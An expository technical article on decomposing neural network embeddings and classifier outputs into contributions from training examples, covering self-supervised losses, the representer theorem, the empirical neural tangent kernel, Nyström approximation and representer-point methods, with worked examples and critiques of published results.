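# Writing neural network embeddings as weighted sums of training examples with the empirical neural tangent kernel

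## Kernels, tangent features and self-supervised losses

An encoder is a function, usually a deep neural network, that turns an input such as a photograph into a vector of numbers called its embedding, or representation. This vector has perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions. Photographs with similar content tend to have nearby embeddings, so a linear classifier trained on the embeddings can often perform a task the encoder wasn't specifically trained for. Explaining why a particular photograph has the embedding it does is much harder than using the embeddings in this way.

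One approach is to ask which training examples put this input where it is in the embedding space. An answer would take the form of a weighted sum,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the embedding of the input $x$, the $x_i$ are training examples, $k(x_i,x)$ is a number measuring how similar $x_i$ is to $x$, and the coefficient $\alpha_i$ is a vector with as many entries as the embedding. Each training example then pushes the embedding along its own direction $\alpha_i$, and pushes harder the more it resembles the input. A neural network does not compute its output in this way. To obtain such a sum one has to build a second model out of the network, a kernel model, and the sum explains that surrogate exactly. Whether it also explains the network is a separate matter.

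The approach is particularly attractive for encoders trained without labels. In *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation*, Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual explanations, which score the features of an input by their effect on a prediction, have no clear meaning when training involves no prediction task. An embedding still depends on the training examples, whether or not they have labels.

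### Five losses that need no labels

A self-supervised objective is a training loss computed from the inputs alone. Most such losses for images start from augmentation, which randomly alters a picture but leaves its content recognisable. Each altered copy is called a view. SimCLR, one of the best-known methods, makes two views of each image by randomly cropping it, distorting its colours and blurring it (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020, *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*). Chen and colleagues found the combination of cropping and colour distortion crucial. They conjectured that crops of one photograph share a colour distribution, so without the distortion a network could match views by colour and learn little else.

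The losses below train an encoder to give similar embeddings to two views of the same image. If that were the only objective, an encoder could satisfy it perfectly by mapping every input to the same point, which would make the embeddings useless. This failure is called collapse, and the losses differ mainly in how they avoid it. Contrastive losses (SimCLR and the spectral contrastive loss) explicitly push apart views of different images, called negative pairs, while non-contrastive losses (Barlow Twins, VICReg and BYOL) don't use negative pairs.

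During training, a small extra network called the projection head usually sits on top of the encoder. The loss applies to the head's output $z$, and users discard the head afterwards. A decomposition of "the embedding" therefore has to specify whether it decomposes the encoder's output or the head's. In the formulas, $z$ is the vector that enters the loss, and for a kernel model $z=f(x)$.

**SimCLR.** A batch of $N$ images yields $2N$ views. If views $i$ and $j$ come from the same image, the loss for that pair is

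$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\tau>0$ is a constant, the temperature. The other $2(N-1)$ views in the batch serve as negatives. Collapse would make all the cosines equal and leave the loss at $\log(2N-1)$, which is what one gets by guessing the partner of view $i$ at random.

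**Spectral contrastive loss.** HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, replace SimCLR's logarithm of summed exponentials by an average of squares:

$$\mathcal L(f)=-2\,\mathbb E\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb E\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big].$$

Here $x$ and $x^+$ are views of one image and $x^-$ is a view of an independently drawn one. The loss comes from a graph whose vertices are all possible views. The weight $w_{xx'}$ of an edge is the probability that a random image yields both $x$ and $x'$, and $w_x$ is the total weight at $x$. Let $\bar A$ be the matrix with entries $w_{xx'}/\sqrt{w_xw_{x'}}$, and look for the best approximation $FF^\top$ to it, where row $x$ of $F$ is $\sqrt{w_x}f(x)$. Squaring one entry of the error gives

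$$\frac{w_{xx'}^2}{w_xw_{x'}}-2w_{xx'}f(x)^\top f(x')+w_xw_{x'}\big(f(x)^\top f(x')\big)^2 .$$

The first term does not involve $f$, and summing the other two over all pairs gives exactly the loss. Minimising the loss therefore amounts to finding the top eigenvectors of $\bar A$. This also explains why the embedding does not collapse to a constant. A constant embedding of length one reaches a loss of $-1$, while an embedding in $\mathbb R^k$ that uses the top $k$ eigenvectors reaches $-(\gamma_1^2+\dots+\gamma_k^2)$, where the largest eigenvalue $\gamma_1$ alone contributes $-1$. Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* that the loss can go to $-\infty$ on a finite sample. In practice, one therefore also has to control the length of the embeddings.

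**Barlow Twins.** Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, compare coordinates of the embedding where the contrastive losses compare images. Let $z^A_b$ and $z^B_b$ be the embeddings of the two views of image $b$, shifted so that every coordinate averages zero over the batch. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{BT}=\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}^2,\qquad C_{ij}=\frac{\sum_b z^A_{b,i}z^B_{b,j}}{\sqrt{\sum_b (z^A_{b,i})^2}\sqrt{\sum_b (z^B_{b,j})^2}} .$$

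The diagonal term discourages coordinates that take the same value for every image, since these cannot have correlation 1 across views. The off-diagonal terms stop all the coordinates from copying a single informative one. Zbontar and colleagues compared the full loss with each part alone by training on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs, and then fitting a linear classifier to the frozen embeddings. Accuracy was 71.4% with the full loss, 57.3% with only the diagonal term, and 0.1% with only the off-diagonal terms.

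**VICReg.** The name stands for variance, invariance and covariance, and Bardes and colleagues introduced the loss in *VICReg* (2021). For batches $Z$ and $Z'$ of $N$ embeddings with $d$ coordinates each, *Radial-VCReg* (2026) gives it as

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_1\, s(Z,Z')+\lambda_2\,[v(Z)+v(Z')]+\lambda_3\,[c(Z)+c(Z')],$$

$$s=\frac1N\sum_i\|z_i-z'_i\|^2,\quad v(Z)=\frac1d\sum_{j}\max\!\Big(0,\gamma-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^j)+\epsilon}\Big),\quad c(Z)=\frac1d\sum_{i\neq j}[\mathrm{Cov}(Z)]_{ij}^2 ,$$

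with $\gamma$ normally set to 1. The variance term $v$ stops collapse directly: with the value $\epsilon=0.0001$ in *VICReg*'s published pseudocode, a coordinate that never varies incurs a cost of 0.99 before averaging, and the cost falls to zero only once the coordinate's standard deviation is about 1. Unlike Barlow Twins, VICReg computes its variances and covariances within each batch of views, and only $s$ connects the two batches.

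**BYOL.** Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, train one network to predict the output of another. The online network has parameters $\theta$ and ends in an additional small network $q_\theta$, the predictor. The target network has parameters $\xi$ and no predictor. If $z_\theta$ is the online output for one view and $z'_\xi$ the target output for the other, the loss is

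$$\mathcal L_{\theta,\xi}=\left\|\frac{q_\theta(z_\theta)}{\|q_\theta(z_\theta)\|}-\frac{z'_\xi}{\|z'_\xi\|}\right\|^2=2-2\,\frac{\langle q_\theta(z_\theta),z'_\xi\rangle}{\|q_\theta(z_\theta)\|\,\|z'_\xi\|},$$

plus the same expression with the views swapped. Gradients change only $\theta$, while $\xi$ follows as a slow moving average of $\theta$. Nothing in the formula rules out collapse, since a constant output gives a loss of zero; what prevents it in practice is the asymmetry of the procedure, with a predictor on one side and a target that the gradient treats as fixed on the other.

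The two families overlap somewhat. Zbontar and colleagues observe that the off-diagonal term in their Barlow Twins loss plays a role similar to the contrastive term in losses like SimCLR's. Accuracy doesn't separate the families very clearly either. In their ImageNet comparison, which used the same 50-layer architecture throughout, a linear classifier reached 69.3% on SimCLR embeddings, 73.2% on Barlow Twins and 74.3% on BYOL. Encoders with similar accuracy may have organised the data quite differently, and decomposing their embeddings into training examples is one way to check.

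### Kernels and the representer theorem

A kernel is a similarity function that equals an inner product of feature vectors,

$$k(x,x')=\langle\phi(x),\phi(x')\rangle .$$

The map $\phi$ sends each input to a vector in a feature space $\mathcal H$, which may have infinitely many dimensions. For inputs with two coordinates, the kernel $k(x,x')=(x^\top x')^2$ corresponds to the features $\phi(x)=(x_1^2,\sqrt2\,x_1x_2,x_2^2)$, which one can check by multiplying out. Kernels are convenient because one can often evaluate $k$ quickly without writing down $\phi$.

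A kernel model of an embedding with $h$ coordinates is linear in the features: $f(x)=W\phi(x)$, where $W$ has rows $w_1,\dots,w_h\in\mathcal H$ and coordinate $r$ of the embedding is $\langle w_r,\phi(x)\rangle$. Its dependence on $x$ can be as nonlinear as $\phi$. Now let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be all the training inputs, counting each view separately, and suppose training minimises

$$\mathcal L\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big)+\lambda\sum_{r=1}^h\|w_r\|^2,\qquad\lambda>0,$$

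where $\mathcal L$ is any function whatever of the $n$ embeddings. The representer theorem, which Kimeldorf and Wahba proved in an early form in 1970 and Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola generalised in 2001, states that every minimiser has the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x),\qquad\alpha_i\in\mathbb R^h .$$

The proof is short. Split each row of $W$ as $w_r=u_r+v_r$, where $u_r$ lies in the span of the training features $\phi(x_1),\dots,\phi(x_n)$ and $v_r$ is orthogonal to all of them. On a training input, the orthogonal part contributes nothing:

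$$\langle w_r,\phi(x_i)\rangle=\langle u_r,\phi(x_i)\rangle+\langle v_r,\phi(x_i)\rangle=\langle u_r,\phi(x_i)\rangle .$$

Deleting $v_r$ therefore leaves every training embedding, and hence $\mathcal L$, unchanged. But if $v_r$ is nonzero, deleting it strictly reduces the penalty $\|w_r\|^2=\|u_r\|^2+\|v_r\|^2$. So every minimizer has $v_r=0$ for all $r$, which means $w_r=\sum_i a_{ir}\phi(x_i)$. Taking the inner product with $\phi(x)$ shows that coordinate $r$ of $f(x)$ is $\sum_i a_{ir}k(x_i,x)$. Collecting $a_{i1},\dots,a_{ih}$ into a vector $\alpha_i$ gives $f(x)=\sum_i k(x_i,x)\alpha_i$.

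The argument compares $\mathcal L$ only with itself at identical values, so it does not require convexity, which the losses above generally lack. The theorem also reduces a search over a possibly infinite-dimensional $W$ to a search over $n\times h$ numbers, but it determines only the form of a solution.

This argument does not guarantee that a minimiser exists. SimCLR's loss depends on the directions of the embeddings, not their lengths, so shrinking $W$ towards zero keeps lowering the penalty without changing $\mathcal L$, and the minimum is never attained. The same is true of Barlow Twins, because it normalises its correlations. Capping the size of $W$ can fix this, and the argument still shows that if a minimiser exists, one exists in the span. The argument does not carry over if the rows of $W$ must be orthonormal, because deleting $v_r$ can violate that constraint.

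It also does not guarantee a unique solution. The spectral contrastive loss depends only on inner products between embeddings, so rotating all embeddings together by $Q$ changes neither the loss nor the penalty. The rotation turns every coefficient $\alpha_i$ into $Q\alpha_i$, which preserves its length but not its individual entries. The VICReg loss is unchanged by at least reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. A non-convex loss can also have minima that are not related by such symmetries. A norm penalty keeps the minimisers inside the span but does not reduce them to one. Zarvandi and colleagues therefore claim too much for these losses when they write that a norm penalty or orthogonality constraints make the optimum over weighted sums the unique optimum over the whole feature space. Esser and colleagues' minimum-norm solution for a simplified Barlow Twins loss contains an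 arbitrary orthogonal matrix.

Attribution has a further ambiguity, even when the function $f$ is fixed. If two training images are identical, any amount of weight can move from one to the other without changing the embeddings. More generally, whenever the training features are linearly dependent, many sets of coefficients give the same $f$. A ranking of examples by coefficient size then depends on which set the method picks.

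BYOL fits the theorem least well, because its target moves during training and it does not minimise one fixed function. Gradient descent also leads to the same form. The gradient of any loss with respect to $W$ is $\sum_i g_i\,\phi(x_i)^\top$, where $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $f(x_i)$. If the rows of $W$ in a kernel model start in the span of the training features, they therefore stay in it at every step, whether or not training reaches a minimum. This still requires a fixed list of views. SimCLR draws fresh augmentations for every batch, so the list keeps growing during training, and kernel versions use a few fixed views per image instead.

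### Linearising a network

None of this yet concerns a neural network, whose output is not linear in its parameters. Linearisation supplies the link. Let $f(x;\theta)\in\mathbb R^h$ be a network with $P$ parameters, choose a point $\theta_0$, and let $J(x)$ be the $h\times P$ matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters at $\theta_0$. The first-order Taylor expansion is

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+J(x)(\theta-\theta_0).$$

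The right-hand side is linear in $\theta$, though still nonlinear in $x$, and the rows of $J(x)$ play the part of features. Splitting $\theta-\theta_0$ as before, into a part that the training gradients span and a part orthogonal to them, gives $\theta-\theta_0=\sum_iJ(x_i)^\top\beta_i$ at a minimum of the regularised loss. The linearised network then becomes

$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x)=f(x;\theta_0)+\sum_{i=1}^n K(x,x_i)\,\beta_i,\qquad K(x,x')=J(x)J(x')^\top .$$

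The function $K$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK). Petersen and Zech (2025) call it the empirical tangent kernel in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*.

For an embedding with $h$ coordinates, $K(x,x')$ is an $h\times h$ matrix. Its entry $(r,s)$ is the inner product of the gradient of output $r$ at $x$ with the gradient of output $s$ at $x'$. Suppose we take one gradient descent step with step size $\eta$ on a loss at $x'$, and let $g$ be the derivative of that loss with respect to the output. The parameters change by $-\eta J(x')^\top g$, and to first order the embedding of $x$ changes by $-\eta K(x,x')g$. The eNTK therefore measures how much training on one input changes the embedding of another. Its off-diagonal entries can be nonzero because the outputs share parameters, so a loss gradient in one coordinate at $x'$ can change a different coordinate at $x$.

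A network with three parameters shows all of this. Take a single number $x$ as input and two outputs,

$$f(x)=\big(a_1\max(0,bx),\;a_2\max(0,bx)\big),\qquad \theta=(a_1,a_2,b)=(2,-1,1).$$

For positive inputs the derivatives are

$$J(x)=\begin{pmatrix}bx&0&a_1x\\0&bx&a_2x\end{pmatrix},\qquad J(1)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\\0&1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J(3)=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&6\\0&3&-3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top-left entry of $K(1,3)$ is $1\cdot3+0\cdot0+2\cdot6=15$, and the full matrix is

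$$K(1,3)=\begin{pmatrix}15&-6\\-6&6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The $-6$ comes entirely from the shared parameter $b$. For a step of size 0.01 that raises the first output at $x'=3$, the kernel predicts that the embedding of $x=1$ will move from $(2,-1)$ to $(2.15,-1.06)$, and it actually moves to $(2.1518,-1.06)$. For a step ten times larger, the kernel predicts $(3.5,-1.6)$ and the actual embedding is $(3.68,-1.6)$. Linearisation is accurate only while the parameters stay in a region where $J$ hardly changes. Very wide networks can meet this condition under some losses.

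The kernel also depends on the parameter values at which one takes the derivatives. Raising $a_1$ from 2 to 3, for example, increases the entry from 15 to 30. This dependence is the main difference from the kernel that Jacot and colleagues described in 2018. They considered the limit of infinite width, where the kernel no longer depends on the random draw of the initial weights and, as Esser and colleagues explain, stays constant during training, a result proved mainly for squared loss. That kernel is a property of the architecture, while the eNTK belongs to one finite network at one setting of its parameters. An eNTK computed after training therefore reflects what the network has learned about which inputs are alike.

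If $K$ is computed after training, however, $\theta_0$ is the trained parameter vector, so the offset $f(x;\theta_0)$ is already the trained embedding and the weighted sum describes only changes beyond it. To get an embedding made up entirely of contributions from training examples, one has to drop the offset and fit a new kernel model that uses $K$ as its similarity. This model may track the network closely, but its coefficients come from the new fit, not from the network's own training.

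Many methods simplify further by replacing the matrix with a single number for each pair of inputs. For example, Zarvandi and colleagues approximate the eNTK by a scalar kernel times the identity matrix, which ignores the effect of one coordinate on another. In the example, this would mean ignoring the $-6$ and treating 15 and 6 as equal. The sum becomes much easier to read because each training example always contributes in the same direction $\alpha_i$.

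### A million training examples

With $n$ training examples, the kernel matrix has $n^2$ entries. For one million examples, that is $10^{12}$ numbers, or 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Using two views per example quadruples this to 16 terabytes. With one view per example, the full matrix-valued eNTK for an embedding with 512 coordinates would take $512^2$ times the original 4 terabytes, or about an exabyte. Standard methods of solving for the coefficients also take time proportional to $n^3$.

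The Nyström approximation, which Williams and Seeger brought to kernel methods in 2000, avoids the full matrix by means of a small set of $m$ training examples, the landmarks. Write $K_{mm}$ for the kernel matrix among the landmarks and $K_{nm}$ for the matrix between all examples and the landmarks. Then

$$K_{nn}\approx K_{nm}K_{mm}^{\dagger}K_{mn},$$

where $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that also exists for singular matrices, and $K_{mn}$ is the transpose of $K_{nm}$. Geometrically, the formula projects every feature vector $\phi(x)$ onto the span of the landmark features and takes inner products there. It is exact for any pair in which at least one feature vector lies in that span, and otherwise it loses the part that sticks out. With a million examples and 1,000 landmarks, $K_{nm}$ takes 4 gigabytes and $K_{mm}$ only 4 megabytes.

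The embedding model shrinks accordingly to

$$f(x)=\sum_{l=1}^m\beta_l\,k(x_l,x),$$

sometimes with a constant vector added. For ridge regression, a kernel method with squared loss, Zarvandi and colleagues cite a result by Rudi and colleagues that a number of landmarks of order $\sqrt n$ is enough for optimal accuracy, which for a million examples suggests about a thousand. They take this as motivation for their own self-supervised setting, which the result does not cover.

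The shorter sum also changes what the coefficients mean. The representer theorem gives every training example a term in the full sum, but the Nyström version has terms only for the selected landmarks. Any other training image can affect the embedding only through the coefficients of landmarks that resemble it. If the training image most similar to a query is not a landmark, it cannot appear in the explanation, however much it contributed to training.

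## Decompositions for classifiers: last-layer, tangent-kernel and fitted versions

A classifier is the easiest deep network to write as a sum over training examples, because its last layer is already a kernel model. The layers below turn an input $x$ into an embedding $\phi(x)$, and the last layer multiplies this by a matrix $W$ to give one score, or logit, per class, $F(x)=W\phi(x)$. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Since every training example has a label, there are also several ways to find the coefficients.

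### Setting the last layer's gradient to zero

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, start from a network whose training loss includes a penalty on the last layer:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(F(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\|W\|^2,\qquad\lambda>0,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of $x_i$. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of $L$ with respect to the logits of $x_i$. At a stationary point the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero, so

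$$\frac1n\sum_i g_i\,\phi(x_i)^\top+2\lambda W=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad W=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\phi(x_i)^\top,\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{g_i}{2\lambda n}.$$

Multiplying by $\phi(x)$ gives the decomposition

$$F(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,\phi(x_i)^\top\phi(x).$$

The classical representer theorem describes minimisers, which nobody can expect to find for a deep network. This version needs only a zero gradient in $W$, and the lower layers can have any weights. However, it takes the embedding as given, so the sum explains how the last layer uses $\phi(x)$ but not why $x$ has that embedding.

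With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, $g_i$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the vector that has a 1 at the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The coefficient of example $i$ for class $j$ is therefore

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{y_{ij}-p_{ij}}{2\lambda n}.$$

A training image that the network fits perfectly has a coefficient of zero and drops out of the sum. An image labelled $j$ has a positive coefficient for class $j$, and every other image has a negative one. Yeh and colleagues call examples with positive contributions excitatory and those with negative ones inhibitory. In many networks, $\phi$ ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the similarities cannot be negative and the label alone determines the sign of the contribution. As expected, their excitatory examples share the test image's class, and their inhibitory examples are similar-looking images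 from other classes.

Most existing networks don't satisfy the condition, either because their training had no such penalty or because it stopped before the gradient vanished. Even a small nonzero gradient matters. If the gradient is $G$, the same algebra gives $W=\sum_i\alpha_i\phi(x_i)^\top+G/(2\lambda)$, and at $\lambda=0.001$ the extra term is $500G$. Yeh and colleagues therefore refit the last layer first. They freeze $\phi$ and minimise the cross-entropy between the original network's probabilities and the new layer's, plus the penalty, which is a convex problem in $W$. The coefficients then measure the gap between the original and refitted probabilities, and the decomposition is exact for the refitted copy. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) suggests that the method could even be classed as intrinsic, meaning a property of a specially built model, since it depends on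 a regularised last layer.

Yeh and colleagues checked the copy on VGG-16, an image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The correlation between the actual probabilities and those computed from the sum was almost 1 on both training and test images. This is a fairly weak check, because most of the points lay near 0 or 1, where agreement on the class is enough to produce a high correlation.

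Their main experiment tested whether the coefficients help people find wrong labels. They flipped 40% of the labels in a two-class problem, automobiles against horses, which left a logistic regression model with a test accuracy of 0.55. A simulated user then inspected training examples in order of $|\alpha_{ij}|$ for their given label and corrected the wrong ones. Over five random splits, this recovered about as many wrong labels as influence functions, which estimate how a test loss would respond to a small change in the weight of one training example. Retraining on the corrected data gave higher accuracy than retraining on data corrected using influence functions, and both methods beat random inspection. However, for cross-entropy $|\alpha_{ij}|$ is proportional to one minus the probability of the given label, so sorting by training loss would produce the same order. The experiment also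 involves no query, so it does not test the similarity half of the decomposition.

After a refit that took about 7 seconds, the method scored every CIFAR-10 training example for one test image in 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions.

### Separating the example from the query

In the last-layer formula, $\alpha_i$ belongs to the training example alone and only the inner product involves the query. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, call the first factor the global importance of the example and the second its local importance. They show that a set of axioms forces this product form. Write $a(i\to x)$ for the score that training example $i$ receives in explaining a scalar output at $x$. The axioms are:

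- *Self-explanation*: an example with zero score for itself has zero score for every input.
- *Symmetric zero*: if two examples have nonzero scores for themselves and the first has zero score for the second, then the second has zero score for the first.
- *Symmetric cycle*: multiplying the scores around any loop of training examples gives the same result in both directions. For three examples, $a(1\to2)\,a(2\to3)\,a(3\to1)=a(3\to2)\,a(2\to1)\,a(1\to3)$.
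- *Continuity*: the score varies continuously with $x$.
- *Irreducibility*: the matrix of scores among any set of training examples has a non-negative determinant.

Scores satisfy all five axioms if and only if $a(i\to x)=\alpha_i k(x_i,x)$ for some numbers $\alpha_i$ and some continuous positive-definite kernel $k$. Scores of this form satisfy the cycle axiom because the product around a cycle contains each $\alpha_i$ and each similarity once, in either direction. The last two axioms make $k$ a proper kernel. A further axiom, efficiency, requires the scores to sum to the model's output. This can hold exactly only if the model lies in the span of the kernel functions at the training points. Otherwise, the scores can at best sum to the closest approximation in that span.

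The theorem is less decisive than it may appear, because the cycle axiom nearly restates the product form and there is no obvious reason why the effects of removing training data should obey it. The axioms also do not determine which kernel to use. Tsai and colleagues consider the last-layer kernel, which recovers representer points, and the eNTK, which includes gradients from every layer. A third option inserts the inverse Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss) between the two gradients, which gives the kernel of influence functions.

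They also compare three sources for the coefficients. The *surrogate derivative* comes from fitting a regularised kernel model to the network's outputs, and equals the scaled loss derivative at the fitted values. This gives a single set of coefficients even when linear dependence among the training features would allow many. The *target derivative* is the derivative of the training loss at the network's own outputs, without the fit. *Tracking* sums those derivatives, multiplied by the learning rate, over training.

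Tracking is closely related to TracIn, an attribution method that Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020. TracIn estimates, to first order, how a gradient step on example $i$ changes the output at $x$, and sums these estimates over saved checkpoints. Each estimate is a coefficient (the negative step size times the loss derivative at $x_i$) times the eNTK. The eNTK changes between checkpoints, so the sum generally can't be written as one coefficient times one kernel. Tsai and colleagues therefore treat TracIn as an extension of their class to several kernels.

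The researchers compared the options on small three-layer convolutional networks trained on two-class versions of two image and two text datasets, with about 6,000 training examples per class. For each test example, they removed the training examples with the most negative scores, in steps of 2% up to 10% of the data, and measured how much the prediction score rose. The table gives the average increases, and higher is better.

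| Kernel and coefficients | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Toxicity (comments) | AG News (articles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, surrogate derivative (representer points) | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Last layer, tracking | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| eNTK after training, surrogate derivative | 1.88 | 2.27 | too costly | too costly |
| eNTK at initialisation, tracking | 3.18 | 1.35 | 0.63 | 1.81 |
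| eNTK after training, tracking | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| TracIn over checkpoints | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| Random removal | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

On CIFAR-10, changing either the kernel or the coefficients of the representer point method raises the score from 1.65 to about 2.3, and changing both raises it to 3.26. The kernel at initialisation scores much lower than the kernel after training, so the similarity depends on what the network has learned. The MNIST results are less favourable to the eNTK. It scores below the last layer with surrogate derivatives, and the two are within each other's error margins with tracking. TracIn scores highest on MNIST, although it does not satisfy the axioms.

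Of the three coefficients, as used here, only the surrogate derivative gives terms that sum to the output of a model fitted to the network, but with the eNTK it predicts the effect of deletion worst on both image datasets. Tsai and colleagues suggest that loss gradients become less informative once training has converged. Accumulated gradients avoid this problem, but multiplying them by a kernel from the end of training gives terms that no longer add up to the prediction.

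### A surrogate fitted to the labels

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, keep the additive decomposition and treat its agreement with the network as something to measure. They compute a kernel from the trained network and then fit a new linear classifier on top of it,

$$S(x)_c=\sum_{i=1}^n W_{c,i}\,\kappa(x,x_i)+b_c,$$

by minimising cross-entropy on the same labelled data. The attribution of example $i$ for class $c$ is

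$$A(x,x_i)^c=W_{c,i}\,\kappa(x,x_i)+\frac{b_c}{n},$$

and summing over $i$ gives the logit $S(x)_c$ exactly. This is the surrogate's logit, not the network's. Yeh and colleagues' refit imitates the original outputs, whereas this fit uses only the labels, so the network enters through the kernel alone.

Their preferred kernel adds up the diagonal of the matrix-valued eNTK and normalises the result:

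$$\kappa(x,x')=\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,K(x,x')}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,K(x,x)\,\mathrm{tr}\,K(x',x')}} .$$

The normalisation makes the kernel a cosine similarity, so the size of the gradients no longer matters. In the earlier network with three parameters, the gradients at $x=3$ are exactly three times those at $x=1$, so the two inputs have a similarity of 1. The full calculation took 389 hours on CIFAR-10 for ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Projecting the gradients onto 10,240 random directions before computing the kernel reduced this to 1.12 hours.

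Engel and colleagues measure faithfulness mainly by Kendall's $\tau$, which here compares how the network and its surrogate rank the test inputs by the probability each gives to the correct class. It is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, $\tau$ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. For ResNet18 it was 0.776, so the surrogate ordered about 89% of pairs as the network did. The surrogate's test accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the network's 93.07%. Any two accurate models trained on the same labels would agree to some extent, so comparing $\tau$ between kernels is more informative than any single value.

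That comparison depends on the measure. For BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, the normalised eNTK reached a $\tau$ of 0.81 and the last-layer kernel only 0.52. On a second measure, which tracks how often the kernel model and the network make the same mistake on the same input, the last-layer kernel scored 0.91 and the normalised eNTK 0.67. A user who wants to understand the network's errors might reasonably choose the last-layer kernel despite its lower $\tau$.

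The gap was clearest on tampered data. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels to one target class, so the trained network assigned any image with the square to that class. They then flagged a test image as tampered if at least three of its five most similar training images had been tampered with. With the normalised eNTK, 99.99% of flags were correct and the method caught every tampered image. With the last-layer kernel, 1.65% of flags were correct and the method missed about half of the tampered images. The test used only similarities, so it supports the kernel but not the fitted coefficients. The surrogate followed the network less closely in this experiment, with a $\tau$ of 0.64 on clean images and 0.57 on tampered ones.

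### When the same examples explain every query

A drawback of splitting importance into global and local parts is that a training example with a large enough coefficient will rank highly whatever the query. If one training image has a coefficient of 0.01 and a similarity of 1 to the query, and another has a coefficient of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.5, the second contributes twenty times as much. Its similarity would have to fall below 0.025 for the first to contribute more. Classifiers make this worse because they tend to give all images of a class similar last-layer embeddings, so the similarities hardly vary from one query to another.

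Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion*, show this happening to representer points. For four CIFAR-10 test images that the network assigned to the same class, the method returned the same three training images in the same order. They also tried four penalties in refitting. For one test image, the top three training images at the smallest penalty included none of the top three at any other penalty.

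This casts doubt on one of Yeh and colleagues' more striking examples. Their animal classifier misclassified 12 antelopes as deer, and the same four training images were among the top inhibitory examples for all 12. All four showed antelopes but were labeled as other animals, so Yeh and colleagues concluded that label noise had led the network to suppress the antelope class. That may be right, but a ranking that barely depends on the query would also give the same four images. Comparing these lists with those for the 166 antelopes that the network classified correctly would help to separate the two explanations.

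Sui and colleagues' remedy avoids the refit. They move the trained last layer $W^\dagger$ a short distance to $W^*$ by one step of gradient ascent and expand the gradient of the loss around $W^*$. Since the gradient at $W^\dagger$ is approximately zero,

$$W^\dagger\approx W^*-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n H^{-1}\nabla L_i(W^*),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss with respect to the last layer and $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Multiplying by $\phi(x)$ gives a sum over training examples that approximates the original network's logits. The inverse Hessian reduces the dominance of examples with large errors. In their demonstration, the four test images now had different lists, and the list for a single image stayed the same over a twentyfold range of step sizes. In finding flipped labels, the gain over representer points was small, about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on film reviews.

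The term $W^*\phi(x)$, however, does not belong to any particular example, so the formula divides it equally among all $n$ training examples. The terms that distinguish examples sum only to $(W^\dagger-W^*)\phi(x)$, which is small because $W^*$ is close to $W^\dagger$ by construction. Read as a sum, the decomposition therefore spreads nearly the whole logit evenly over the training set, and the ranking of examples comes from a small remainder that closely resembles an influence function. Sui and colleagues find that this decomposition and influence functions pick similar images.

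Normalising the kernel, as Engel and colleagues do, stops examples with large gradients from dominating through the similarity, but it doesn't limit the coefficients. In every attribution they plotted, the logit came mainly from the bulk of the training set, and the highest-ranked images contributed little by comparison. They conclude that showing only the top few images can mislead. They also attribute this broad spread of contributions to the normalisation, so whether a prediction appears to rest on a few examples or on thousands depends partly on the choice of kernel.

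### Beyond the first-order expansion

The eNTK versions all rely on a first-order expansion, which causes some of their error. In *Novel Kernel Models and Exact Representor Theory for Neural Networks*, Shilton, Rana and colleagues (2024) look for an exact formula for a network of ordinary width. They first use a new kernel to describe how a bounded change in a network's weights changes its function, and prove that the neural tangent kernel is a first-order approximation to this new kernel. For technical reasons, the new kernel does not yield a sum over training examples, but a second kernel does, for layer-by-layer networks and for one step of gradient descent without regularisation.

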